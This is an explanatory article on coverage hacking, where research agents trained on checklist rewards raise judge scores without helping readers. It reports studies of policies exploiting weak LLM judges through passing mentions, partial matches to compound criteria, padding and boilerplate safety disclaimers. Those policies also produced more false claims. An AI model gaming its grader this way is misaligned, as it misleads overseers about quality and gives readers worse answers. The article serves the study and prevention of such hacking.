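# Coverage hacking in research reports trained on checklist rewards

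## How a checklist becomes a reward for a research report

Coverage hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model in training raises its score in a way its designers did not want. It occurs in deep-research agents, which are language models that search, read sources and write long reports with citations. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted towards the attempts that score well. A second language model, the judge, scores each report by marking which items on a checklist it covers. A report may cover more items because it answers the question better. But a longer report also tends to cover more, as does one that names every candidate answer or repeats phrases the checklist is likely to contain. Coverage hacking means raising the score in ways like these when the reader gets an answer that is no better,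 or is worse.

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) describe how such an agent works. At each step, the model either writes out some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool and adds the result to its context, or starts on the final answer, where it ties its claims to the passages it found. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer agents of this kind. DR Tulu is a small open one with eight billion parameters. Its makers released the code, data and prompts, so readers can see unusually clearly how it was trained.

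### Why a report has no answer key

Reinforcement learning works most simply where a program can check the result. A mathematics problem has a final answer and a piece of code has tests. Developers of open search agents mostly stayed close to this pattern and trained on short factual questions. Skill at those carries over badly: Search-R1, one such agent, averaged 14.9 points on the four report-writing benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used, against 65.6 for DR Tulu. (Part of the gap comes from citations, which Search-R1 does not produce.)

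A program cannot grade a report on, say, treatments for chronic insomnia by matching it against a reference answer, because two good reports may hardly share a sentence. The question also does not specify how much detail the reader wants or which comparisons matter, and the judge may lack the outside knowledge needed to check the report.

One way to score a research report is to ask a judge for an overall mark out of ten. Another is to train a reward model on human preferences between answers, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models overfit to surface features such as length and formatting. Partly to avoid this kind of gaming, they used a checklist instead, which most of the literature calls a rubric. It is a list of criteria written for one question, each with a weight and each small enough for a judge to mark on its own.

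Checklists had already been used as tests. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, is the checklist test that appears most often in this literature. Gunjal and colleagues turned the checklist into a reward. They gave a language model a reference answer to each question and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, sampled 16 answers per question from the model in training, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The questions were medical and scientific, and the model answered them without search. Their best variant, in which the judge read the whole checklist and gave one rating, scored up to 31% higher (relative) on HealthBench than training on an overall mark. Adding up weighted marks for each criterion did somewhat worse, and Gunjal and colleagues called it potentially brittle, but it lets a developer see where each point came from.

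*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* also appeared in July 2025. It dealt with everyday instructions and used a different training method, direct preference optimization (DPO). The judge scored two responses to each instruction on every checklist item, and the model learned to prefer the higher-scoring response. In the first experiments, the model sometimes gamed the checklist by writing a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The remedy was to add an item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, requiring the response to address the request directly and stay on topic.

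Researchers have since used weighted checklists to train research agents. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call rubric rewards an increasingly common way to improve these agents. They trained their own eight-billion-parameter agent on about 9,000 question-checklist pairs.

Experts are too expensive to write all these criteria, so the DR Tulu team ran a search on most of the training questions and had a language model use the results to list what a good answer must contain. They also changed the checklists during training. Searching first helps because a model writing criteria from memory tends to write vague ones, which a report can satisfy with a passing mention. Shao and colleagues counted how many criteria were specific, such as "should mention benchmarks A and B" rather than "should discuss benchmarks". They found that 22% of the criteria written from memory were specific,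 compared with 56% of those written after a search.

Using a single checklist for every question would take even less work. Shao and colleagues tried one that asked for comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence. After 500 training steps, the score on one of their four benchmarks had risen by about seven points, and the scores on the other three had fallen. With criteria written for each question after a search, the score on the same benchmark rose by about nine points, and only one of the others fell noticeably.

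### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. In each step of DR Tulu's training, the policy wrote eight reports on each of 32 questions. The eight reports differ because the policy samples its words with some randomness and because different searches return different sources.

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then received the question, one report and one criterion at a time, with instructions to judge only the aspect in the criterion. It gave a score of 0, 1 or 2, which the software halved, so each criterion was scored as missed (0), half met (0.5) or met (1). The judge therefore assessed the report's overall quality only if a criterion covered it.

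The score of a report is

score = (sum of weight × mark, over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and a report that has the fault loses points. Here is an invented checklist for the insomnia question, with the marks of one report:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names cognitive behavioural therapy as the first treatment to try | 5 | 1 | 5 |
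| Compares it with sleeping pills in the short and the long run | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gives the size of the effect found in trials | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mentions keeping a sleep diary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends antihistamines for long-term use | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The report earns 5.5 points and the positive weights total 11, so its score is 0.5. Without the bad advice on antihistamines, it would have scored 7.5/11, or 0.68. Adding the effect size would also have raised the score to 0.68, even with the bad advice left in, which is a weakness of any weighted sum.

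The score does not go into the update as it stands. DR Tulu and Zhu and colleagues' agent both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, which compares each report only with the other reports on the same question:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The update then raises the probability of reports with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage and with a cap on how far one step can go. The same advantage applies to every word the model wrote in that attempt, so if one sentence earned the extra mark, the padding around it is reinforced equally.

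In a group of four reports with scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.54, the mean is 0.51 and the standard deviation is about 0.0173. The last report therefore has an advantage of 0.03/0.0173, or about 1.7, and the other three get about −0.58 each. The difference of 0.04 is tiny, slightly less than the value of half a mark for the sleep diary on the insomnia checklist (0.5/11, or about 0.045). But if the last report had scored 0.90, its advantage would be the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to its lead. When one report leads and the rest are tied, its advantage is always the square root of the number of other reports, which is about 2.6 in a group of eight.

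(The figure of 1.7 assumes that one divides by four when computing the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention, and dividing by three gives 1.5. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that low variation within a group makes for large advantages. If the four scores were instead 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.54, the last report would still be 0.03 above the mean, but its advantage would be only 0.2 because the scores vary more. An easy gain in coverage therefore earns a large advantage when the reports are otherwise level, and a much smaller one while they still differ in substance. Some of these small leads will be errors by the judge. Random errors should roughly cancel over many groups, but a habit of the judge, such as giving half a mark to any mention of the topic,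 favours the same way of writing every time.

GRPO uses only relative scores, so some differences between scoring formulas matter less than they seem to. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each fault a report avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, including penalties. The insomnia report scores 7.5/13, or 0.58, by this formula. For any one question, though, the two formulas differ only by a fixed shift and a fixed scale. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common divisor also cancels. The two formulas would therefore train the policy identically, as long as the checklist is the whole reward.

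Research agents are usually trained on a checklist score combined with other rewards. In Zhu and colleagues' agent, the checklist score makes up half of the reward, and the rest comes from output format (0.2), citation quality (0.2) and use of the search tool (0.1). DR Tulu has similar additional rewards, but its team switched the citation reward off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps and back on only at step 3,350. In between, the other additional rewards checked for the right tags and counted searches, up to three, so only the checklist score depended on the report's content. When eight reports tie on format and searches, which is to be expected once the policy has learned the format, even a small difference in checklist scores determines the whole advantage.

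### Learning a checklist from its marks

The policy is not given the checklist during training. DR Tulu's prompt explains the tools, the tags and the citation format, then gives the question, and only the judge receives the criteria. A model could still game the checklist without access to it.

The policy can learn what the checklist rewards without reading it, because the scores depend on the checklist. The policy writes varied reports, some features of those reports earn points, and the training update makes those features more common. DR Tulu's training run produced about a million reports (4,000 steps, 32 questions per step, eight reports per question) on roughly 9,000 questions, so each question came up about fourteen times. A trick that earns points on only one question can therefore be reinforced at about fourteen steps, while one that works on most questions can be reinforced at nearly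 every step.

Yang and colleagues note that training sets contain generic criteria, such as "well-organized", that recur across many questions. A model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary meets that criterion each time, whatever the summary contains. They trained models of up to eight billion parameters on medical and science checklists, without search, and found that late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

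Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which a report meets by containing something (a fact, a caveat, a heading), made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something (an error, irrelevant material), made up 8.6%. Physicians' criteria in HealthBench were less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Because the required facts change with each question, a policy can't learn from this pattern which fact the next checklist will include, but it can learn that adding another relevant-looking fact often raises the score and seldom lowers it. Neither count covers checklists written for search agents, so the proportions may differ for those, though a model told to list what a good answer must contain will presumably also write mostly presence criteria.

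Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the unseen checklists a policy has absorbed. For this test only, they put the checklist into the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. Then they computed the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers when it is given only the question. If the checklist strongly affects what the policy writes, the answers become much less probable without it. This drop in probability shrank over training, which means that the policy, given only the question, had come to write more as it would with the checklist in its prompt. These were again medical and science answers written without search by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, for part of the work, two larger models of the same family.

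The narrowing of the gap tracked something close to real quality, so it should not be read as a measure of hacking. Within each of the four main runs, the amount of narrowing rose and fell with the score from a panel of three stronger judges (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). The gap kept narrowing to the end of the runs with a strong training judge, but stopped partway through those with a weak one. In the weak-judge runs, the panel's score also stopped rising, while the training judge's score kept climbing. By then the policy had learned about as much as it would of what the criteria ask for, and much of what it learned afterwards was what the judge would accept instead.

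## Telling coverage hacking from thoroughness

Training on a checklist is supposed to raise the coverage score, so a higher score alone is not a sign of hacking. A policy is coverage hacking when its coverage score has risen but its answers are no better for readers by some standard that the reward did not use. This definition does not require intent, so a policy that pads because padding earned points is hacking even if nothing inside the model represents a checklist or a judge.

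The second condition needs a working definition of "better for the reader". The annotator guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contain a usable one: how informative a report is, and how well it supports a decision, for someone with the need that the question expresses. They also include marking a report down for padding, redundancy and coverage that goes beyond the question. Human comparisons of this kind are expensive, so researchers often use substitutes. They may test a policy on criteria that were never in the reward (held-out criteria), count false claims, or have a language model compare two answers without seeing any checklist (rubric-free judging).

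A substitute for the training reward only helps if it doesn't depend on the faulty part of that reward. A stronger judge that grades the same reports against the same checklist can catch the training judge's mistakes, but it will still miss anything the checklist leaves out.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a policy learns to write longer reports, its score goes up, and readers do find the longer reports more useful. That is thoroughness, however many points it earned. The difficulty is knowing when it has happened. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested three commercial research agents on 101 questions with checklists that people had written. Google's agent averaged about 7,500 words and scored 67.7%, OpenAI's averaged 6,300 words and scored 66.4%, and Perplexity's averaged 1,800 words and scored 56.6%. For the Google and OpenAI agents, longer reports also tended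 to score higher than shorter ones by the same agent, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.28. (That is a loose relation: length accounts for only 6 to 8% of the variation in scores.)

Sharma and colleagues see two possible reasons why longer reports score higher. Comprehensive reports may meet more criteria, or the judge may give higher marks for length even when it marks one item at a time. They lean towards the first explanation, but concede that only an experiment that varies length while holding the information constant could settle the question.

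Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, ran something close to that experiment. They derived checklists from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and used them to score ten research agents. Longer reports again scored higher. But when they padded 30 reports with 40% irrelevant text, or with duplicated paragraphs, the scores did not detectably rise. Deleting the passages that answered one of the checklist's questions cut the average score on that question from 0.64 to 0.21. This is decent evidence that the judge's scores depended on content. It is weaker evidence on whether padding raises scores, because a sample of 30 reports could only rule out gains above about three points, and the gain predicted from the observed link between length and score was 3.1. The padding was also crude. A policy in training would be more likely to learn on-topic filler, which they did not test.

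*DRBench Pro* (2026) reran seven models on 24 research tasks with a common target of 1,200 words. The models still differed in how much they covered, though some changed places in the ranking. So length does not explain all of the lead that some agents have in coverage.

A longer report can also be better for one reader and worse for another. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's agent produced 111 citations, 81% of them accurate, while Perplexity's produced 31, 90% of them accurate. Google's list therefore had about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity. The longer list gives 62 more accurate references to someone who is compiling a bibliography and will check every source, but it exposes someone who will act on the report without checking to seven times as many inaccurate ones. Whether the second condition holds depends on which of these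 readers asked the question.

A literature survey raises a different problem because its reader asked for breadth. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA as a benchmark of 21,400 research questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question. Many of the criteria come from published survey and review articles. If someone asks for a survey of insomnia treatments, a paragraph on one more treatment raises the score and helps the reader. In an answer to "does melatonin help with jet lag?", the same paragraph can raise the score only if the checklist is broader than the question, and the reader has to skip it. A reader therefore can't identify coverage hacking from the text of a report alone.

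Even where breadth is welcome, experts do not cover everything. Wang and colleagues found that a financial report typically addressed only about 54% of the questions that recur across reports of its type. The typical figure was 73% for reports on individual companies and 33% for retrospective reviews. Some omissions are probably due to oversight or lack of space. In other cases, the writers must have decided that a topic did not matter, and a checklist that pools topics from many reports cannot credit those decisions.

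The last hard case is a report that gains points only because the judge misread it. The invented insomnia checklist in the previous section had a criterion for comparing cognitive behavioural therapy with sleeping pills in the short and the long run. If a report mentions sleeping pills once in passing and the judge gives it full marks for the comparison, the score rises and the reader gains nothing, so both conditions hold.

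It seems odd to call this hacking, though, if the policy would have written that sentence anyway. A single misreading is just noise. Misreadings become a problem when the reward makes passing mentions more common, because then the policy's writing has shifted towards what the judge misreads. So the definition works better applied to a policy's average over many questions than to a single report.

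### Judge errors and incomplete checklists

Judge errors and incomplete checklists can both make the coverage score a poor measure of how much a report helps the reader. The judge may credit a report with something it does not contain, as with the passing mention of sleeping pills. Or the judge may mark every criterion correctly, but the checklist leaves out something that matters to the reader. For example, a report could deserve every positive point on the insomnia checklist and also recommend a dangerous dose of a sleeping pill. It would lose no points, because the only bad advice on the checklist concerns antihistamines.

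The distinction matters because a better judge fixes judge error but not an incomplete checklist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward function that the set fails to capture. This means someone could want something that a given checklist misses. Whether actual readers do, and how much the omission matters to them, are empirical questions.

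Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured both faults in a May 2026 study. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in four separate runs, pairing medical or science questions with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The runs were otherwise identical. The model wrote 16 answers of up to 2,000 tokens to each question and learned by GRPO. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then regraded the answers with the same checklists.

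Before training, they had compared candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 questions in each field:

| Training judge | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The last two columns give undeserved credits as a share of all marks. Both judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit, and a policy can exploit undeserved credit to increase its reward.

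Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks by human experts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal importance and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and so did the strong training judge. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members were therefore no closer to the experts than the strong judge, one of the judges they were supposed to be checking. This makes the panel better suited to giving a second opinion than to establishing the truth, although the study partly compensates by counting a credit as wrong only when all three members reject it.

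### What the policy learned from a weak judge

The study's main measure of judge error is the exploitation rate. During training, the judge begins to credit answers with criteria that it did not credit before. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

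Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, about two in three of the policy's new points in medicine were for things that no panel member could find in the answer. Under the strong judge, the rate showed no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

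A rising exploitation rate does not quite prove that the policy had found the judge's weak spots. Any judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some new criteria at every stage. As real improvements run out, those mistakes make up a larger share of the newly credited criteria, even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. Exploitation is the better explanation because the weak training judge's score kept climbing to the end of the run, which random mistakes would not cause, while the panel's score peaked around the middle and then slipped.

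HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' criteria, showed the same pattern with a different judge and different checklists. The policy trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The paper puts the loss at a quarter, but its table gives 19%. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

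Even after its scores slipped, the weak-judge policy scored higher than the original model on HealthBench and with the panel. Judged by a better judge with a checklist, it learned something useful in the first half of the run and, on balance, started hacking only in the second half.

The judge's mistakes were mostly of a few recurring types. The examples below apply them to the insomnia checklist.

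- **Partial credit for compound criteria.** The criterion has several parts and the judge accepts some of them as the whole. A report compares therapy with pills in the short run only, and gets full marks. Or the criterion requires three examples, each with an explanation, and the report gives bare names.
- **Treating implicit content as explicit.** The judge fills in a claim that the report never makes. A report describes cognitive behavioural therapy at length, and the judge credits it with naming the therapy as the first treatment to try. In a variant of this error, the report makes the recommendation but leaves out the reason that the criterion asks for.
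- **Imprecise matching.** The judge accepts a neighbouring concept, such as general advice on sleep habits in place of cognitive behavioural therapy, or accepts any passage on the right topic. A report mentions that trials exist, and the judge credits it with giving the size of the effect.

The first type is striking because the marking prompt explicitly told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if every part of it was met. The prompt made an exception for lists that begin with "such as" or "including", where one example was enough. All three types reward a policy for coming close to many criteria without fully meeting them. One proposed remedy is to use criteria that require the judge to point to evidence.

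Language models produced the classification, with GPT-5.4 writing a one-sentence diagnosis of each error and a smaller model sorting the diagnoses. The classification describes what the judge got wrong but doesn't explain why. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on flawed judges and checklists in general, arguing that it overlooks what makes judges vulnerable.

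### A signal for when to stop

A developer who could afford to have a frontier panel mark every answer would have little reason to train with a weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no outside judge. They found one in the drop in probability that the previous section described, and they call it the self-internalization gap. For an answer that the policy wrote with the checklist in its prompt,

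gap = log-probability of the answer given the question alone − log-probability of the answer given the question and the checklist

The gap is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns. The proposal is to stop training when it stops closing.

In the three medical runs under the weak judge, the gap was best at step 250 for the 7B model, step 200 for the 14B and step 325 for the 32B. The panel's score was best at steps 250, 200 and 400. Stopping when the gap was best would have lowered the panel's final score by at most 0.13% from its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training judge's score peaked. Both losses are small, so the gap seems more useful as a warning than as a way to improve quality.

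The gap does not seem to close merely because answers become longer and more formulaic, which would make most of their words easy to predict with or without a checklist. Answers grew most under the weak judge (4.1 times as long in medicine, against 2.8 times under the strong one), and in those runs the gap stopped closing. Nor is the gap probably closing because the answers written with the checklist get worse. The panel's marks for those answers stayed high, between 0.75 and 0.83 in the medical run under the weak judge.

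Before this training, the original model already scored 0.75 when it had the checklist in its prompt. Without the checklist, the trained policy never scored above 0.38. The model could evidently write most of what the criteria required from the start, so a good part of what it had to learn was how to guess the criteria.

The signal measures how close the policy has come to the checklist, so it cannot detect anything the checklist leaves out. Under the strong judge in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end of the run. A developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop, even though this was the run that the incomplete checklist damaged.

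### When a correct judge prefers the worse answer

To look for that damage, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final answers of the medical policy trained under the strong judge with those of the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the checklist. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

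The same three models judged with and without the checklist, so the difference does not come from one set of judges being more capable. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 of the questions. On 304 of those, or 70%, the trained model won with the checklist and the original model won without it.

In the rubric-free comparison, the panel also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall:

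| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness, which is closest to what the checklist rewards, is the only dimension that improved.

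The rubric-free judges were not entirely neutral, however. Their instructions were to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible for grading medical answers, but it penalizes almost exactly the kind of answer that the policy had learned to write. With more neutral instructions, the overall rating might have fallen less. It is harder to attribute the loss of nearly three points out of seven on conciseness to the instructions.

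The result is also much milder on HealthBench's questions, where the same policy lost only 0.24 points overall. Among questions where a majority vote gave a winner under both methods, the rubric-free judges preferred the original model on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that effects are smaller on HealthBench because its checklists are more balanced, but that cannot explain the rubric-free ratings, since those judges saw no checklist and the policy had not trained on HealthBench's. A likelier reason is that the answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length, whereas they nearly tripled on the study's own medical questions.

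The other runs showed the same pattern. In medicine, overall quality under rubric-free judging fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. (The 0.95 comes from a comparison across runs and differs slightly from the 1.02 in the table.) In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. A better judge prevented much of the harm, but the trained model remained worse than the original in every run. It came closest in the science run with the strong judge, where it won only 37.6% of comparisons.

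The verdict on the weak-judge medical run depends on the standard for judging it. The panel with a checklist rated its answers better overall than at the start, but they were rated much worse than at the start in judging without a rubric. Anyone who reports that a policy is or is not coverage hacking has to name the standard they used.

### What the checklists left out

Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and their breakdown suggests how the policy earned its points. Specific assertions, such as stating a particular medical fact, accounted for 49.4% of all the weight. Listing items accounted for another 17.9%, style for 11.3% and safety disclaimers for 8.4%.

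Over the strong medical run, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, unsurprisingly, since a policy can add a line about consulting a doctor to almost any answer. The rubric-free rating for safety fell slightly.

Meanwhile the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the numbers of factual claims and false claims both rose. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each question through eight stages of training to see how these changes were related. Pooling the questions would have been misleading because hard questions have low coverage and many errors, which can hide that coverage and errors rise together on any one question.

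Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more false claims only because it made more claims overall. The reader still gets more false claims. If an answer grows from ten claims to thirty and one in ten is false throughout, the number of false claims rises from one to three. Meeting absence criteria was unrelated to length.

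Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance between presence and absence criteria explains the damage. Someone writing a checklist can list the facts an answer should contain, but can hardly list every way it might be bloated or subtly wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but their evidence is correlational. They did not train a policy on checklists with a different balance to see whether the damage shrank, and adding up the marks might produce the same behaviour whatever the balance.

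Adding more absence criteria is an obvious next step, but it may be difficult because judges can disagree widely about whether a report has a flaw. Wang and colleagues had two judges mark the same financial reports and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for whether a report contained a required piece of analysis, but the median was 0.16 across ten general rules about flaws in argument. For one flaw, one judge flagged 341 cases and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common. A reward built on rules like these would depend heavily on the choice of judge. The wording may partly explain the disagreement, since the rules left judges to decide, for example, when a claim was "overstated". Narrower absence criteria, such as the one about antihistamines, should be easier to mark, but whoever writes them has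 to foresee each fault.

### How far the result carries

Language models made every judgment of the trained policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, including the counts of false claims, so a bias shared by the judging models would affect all of these results. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and their error bars reflect the choice of test questions, not variation between repeated training runs. The size of the reversal in medicine is therefore less certain than the reported percentages make it appear, though its direction is the same in all four runs.

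None of the policies in the study searched for information. A research agent can look up a claim before making it, which might reduce the number of false claims, but it also has far more material to pad with. We can't tell from the study which effect would be larger.

Some evidence comes from search agents and human readers, though not from a training experiment. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's entries in a public evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, in which systems search a large collection of web documents and write cited reports of up to 1,024 words. Human assessors compared reports from two of the team's systems side by side. The reports averaged 754 words for the system using the open-weight model GLM-5 and 937 for the one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

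In the first batch, of 17 topics, the assessors judged each report as a whole and preferred the GLM-5 reports, even though these covered fewer of the items on the evaluation's checklist. In the second batch, of 25 topics, the guidelines directed the assessors to a list of facts that a good report should contain, and they preferred the longer GPT-5.6-Sol reports, though the difference was not statistically significant by topic. The topics changed along with the guidelines, so the list may not have caused the switch. But Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same switch in their panel, which favoured the fuller answer when it had a checklist and the other answer when it did not.

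## Length inflation and length penalties

A checklist reward encourages a policy to write longer reports, whether or not the reader benefits. Length inflation is growth in a report's text that earns credit by chance or through judge preference. Text earns credit by chance when a policy without access to the checklist writes more paragraphs and some of them happen to satisfy checklist items, which a careful judge will rightly credit. It earns credit through judge preference when the judge scores a long report higher than a short one with the same content.

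A better judge corrects a preference for length, but it would still correctly give credit to a paragraph that meets a criterion by chance. An experimenter can separate the two causes by adding text irrelevant to the question. If the score rises, the judge's preference for length must be responsible.

### Why one more paragraph pays

Suppose each paragraph of a report has a 5% chance of meeting any given criterion, independently of the other paragraphs. One paragraph misses the criterion with probability 0.95, and n paragraphs all miss it with probability 0.95^n. So

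expected coverage = 1 − 0.95^n

The nth paragraph adds 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1), which is the chance that it meets a criterion that every earlier paragraph missed. This gain shrinks but never reaches zero, so without a length penalty the policy always does better by writing on. The last column of the table shows what happens if each paragraph costs 0.01:

| Paragraphs | Expected coverage | Gain from the next paragraph | Coverage minus penalty |
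| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 0.030 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.018 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 81% | 0.0097 | 0.49 |
| 40 | 87% | 0.0064 | 0.47 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.0023 | 0.35 |

The 32nd paragraph adds slightly more than the penalty of 0.01 and the 33rd slightly less, so the reward peaks at 32 paragraphs, with coverage of about 81%. Doubling the penalty to 0.02 lowers the best length to 18 paragraphs and the coverage to 60%.

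How much the reader gains from each added paragraph depends on the number of criteria. The checklists that Sharma and colleagues collected for research agents average about 26 criteria per question. With that many, the first paragraph meets 1.3 criteria on average, but the 41st adds only 0.17, so the reader must by then read about six paragraphs for each further criterion met. Someone compiling a survey might accept that, but most other readers would probably prefer a shorter report.

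A capable policy would write its most promising paragraphs first, so a real curve should rise faster and flatten sooner than this one. The formula also leaves out absence criteria, which could lower a longer report's score. These criteria may have too little weight to stop reports from getting longer. They had little weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' checklists, and the medical answers in that study grew longer even under the strong judge.

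### Judge preference without a checklist

Chance can play no part in one creative-writing case, because the reward had no checklist. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model in two ways, using mostly Chinese data. In one run, a reward model built from human preferences gave each response a single number. In the other, a judge compared responses in pairs. The software picked one response at random from each group, and every response in the group earned +1 if the judge scored it above that one and −1 if not.

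| | Single-number reward | Pairwise judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of redundant explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on the in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |

The model with the single-number reward wrote 45% longer responses. Much of the extra length was redundant explanation, meaning text after the piece that praised it or argued that it met the user's request. If the explanations count towards the total length, they make up 359 of the 580 extra units.

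The two benchmarks rank the models' writing in opposite order. Jia and colleagues attribute the high WritingBench score to reward hacking, because they saw some of that model's responses degenerate into unreadable text. Their in-house scorer is also a reward model, though they report that its scores agree well with human ratings. The two runs used different training algorithms as well as different rewards, so it isn't clear how much of the shortening came from the pairwise judge.

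A checklist should leave less room for a preference for longer text. If a judge only has to decide whether a report compares therapy with sleeping pills, the amount of text around the comparison is less likely to affect its decision.

### Length and score in research reports

Benchmarks of research agents allow a rough test of this. The judge in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark could give half marks, which are presumably the easiest credit to earn with a passing mention. When Sharma and colleagues counted half marks as zero, the longest reports lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if they owed their lead to half marks. Google's agent's score fell by 6.2 points and OpenAI's by 6.7, while Perplexity's, with reports about a quarter as long as Google's, fell by 7.9.

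Wang and colleagues' study of Chinese financial reports is more useful because two judges marked the same reports with the same checklists. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, scores rose by 9.2 points for each unit of log length, or about 6.4 points per doubling of length. (The increase was still 8.6 points per unit after adjusting for how many web pages the agent had read.) With GPT-6-luna, scores rose by 5.7 points per unit, or about 4 points per doubling. Since the reports were identical, the difference must come from the judges. Either DeepSeek's model gave long reports too much credit or OpenAI's model overlooked some of their content, and we can't determine which from the slopes alone.

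The earlier padding test on 30 of these reports does not settle the question either. With the flatter slope, a 40% longer report should gain only 1.9 points, and the test was too small to detect a gain that small.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason for caution in interpreting slopes of this kind. For each of six judges, longer answers to a question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. But the answers came from two families of models with almost the same mean score (0.875 and 0.868), even though answers averaged about 230 characters in the first family and about 520 in the second. The paper concludes that on any one question the answer that covers more criteria is also longer, and that the judges reward the coverage.

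That is probably right, but the comparison between families is weaker than it looks. If the models with short answers also knew more, a length bonus could have raised the other family to the same score. The answers were also only one to several sentences long, much shorter than a research report.

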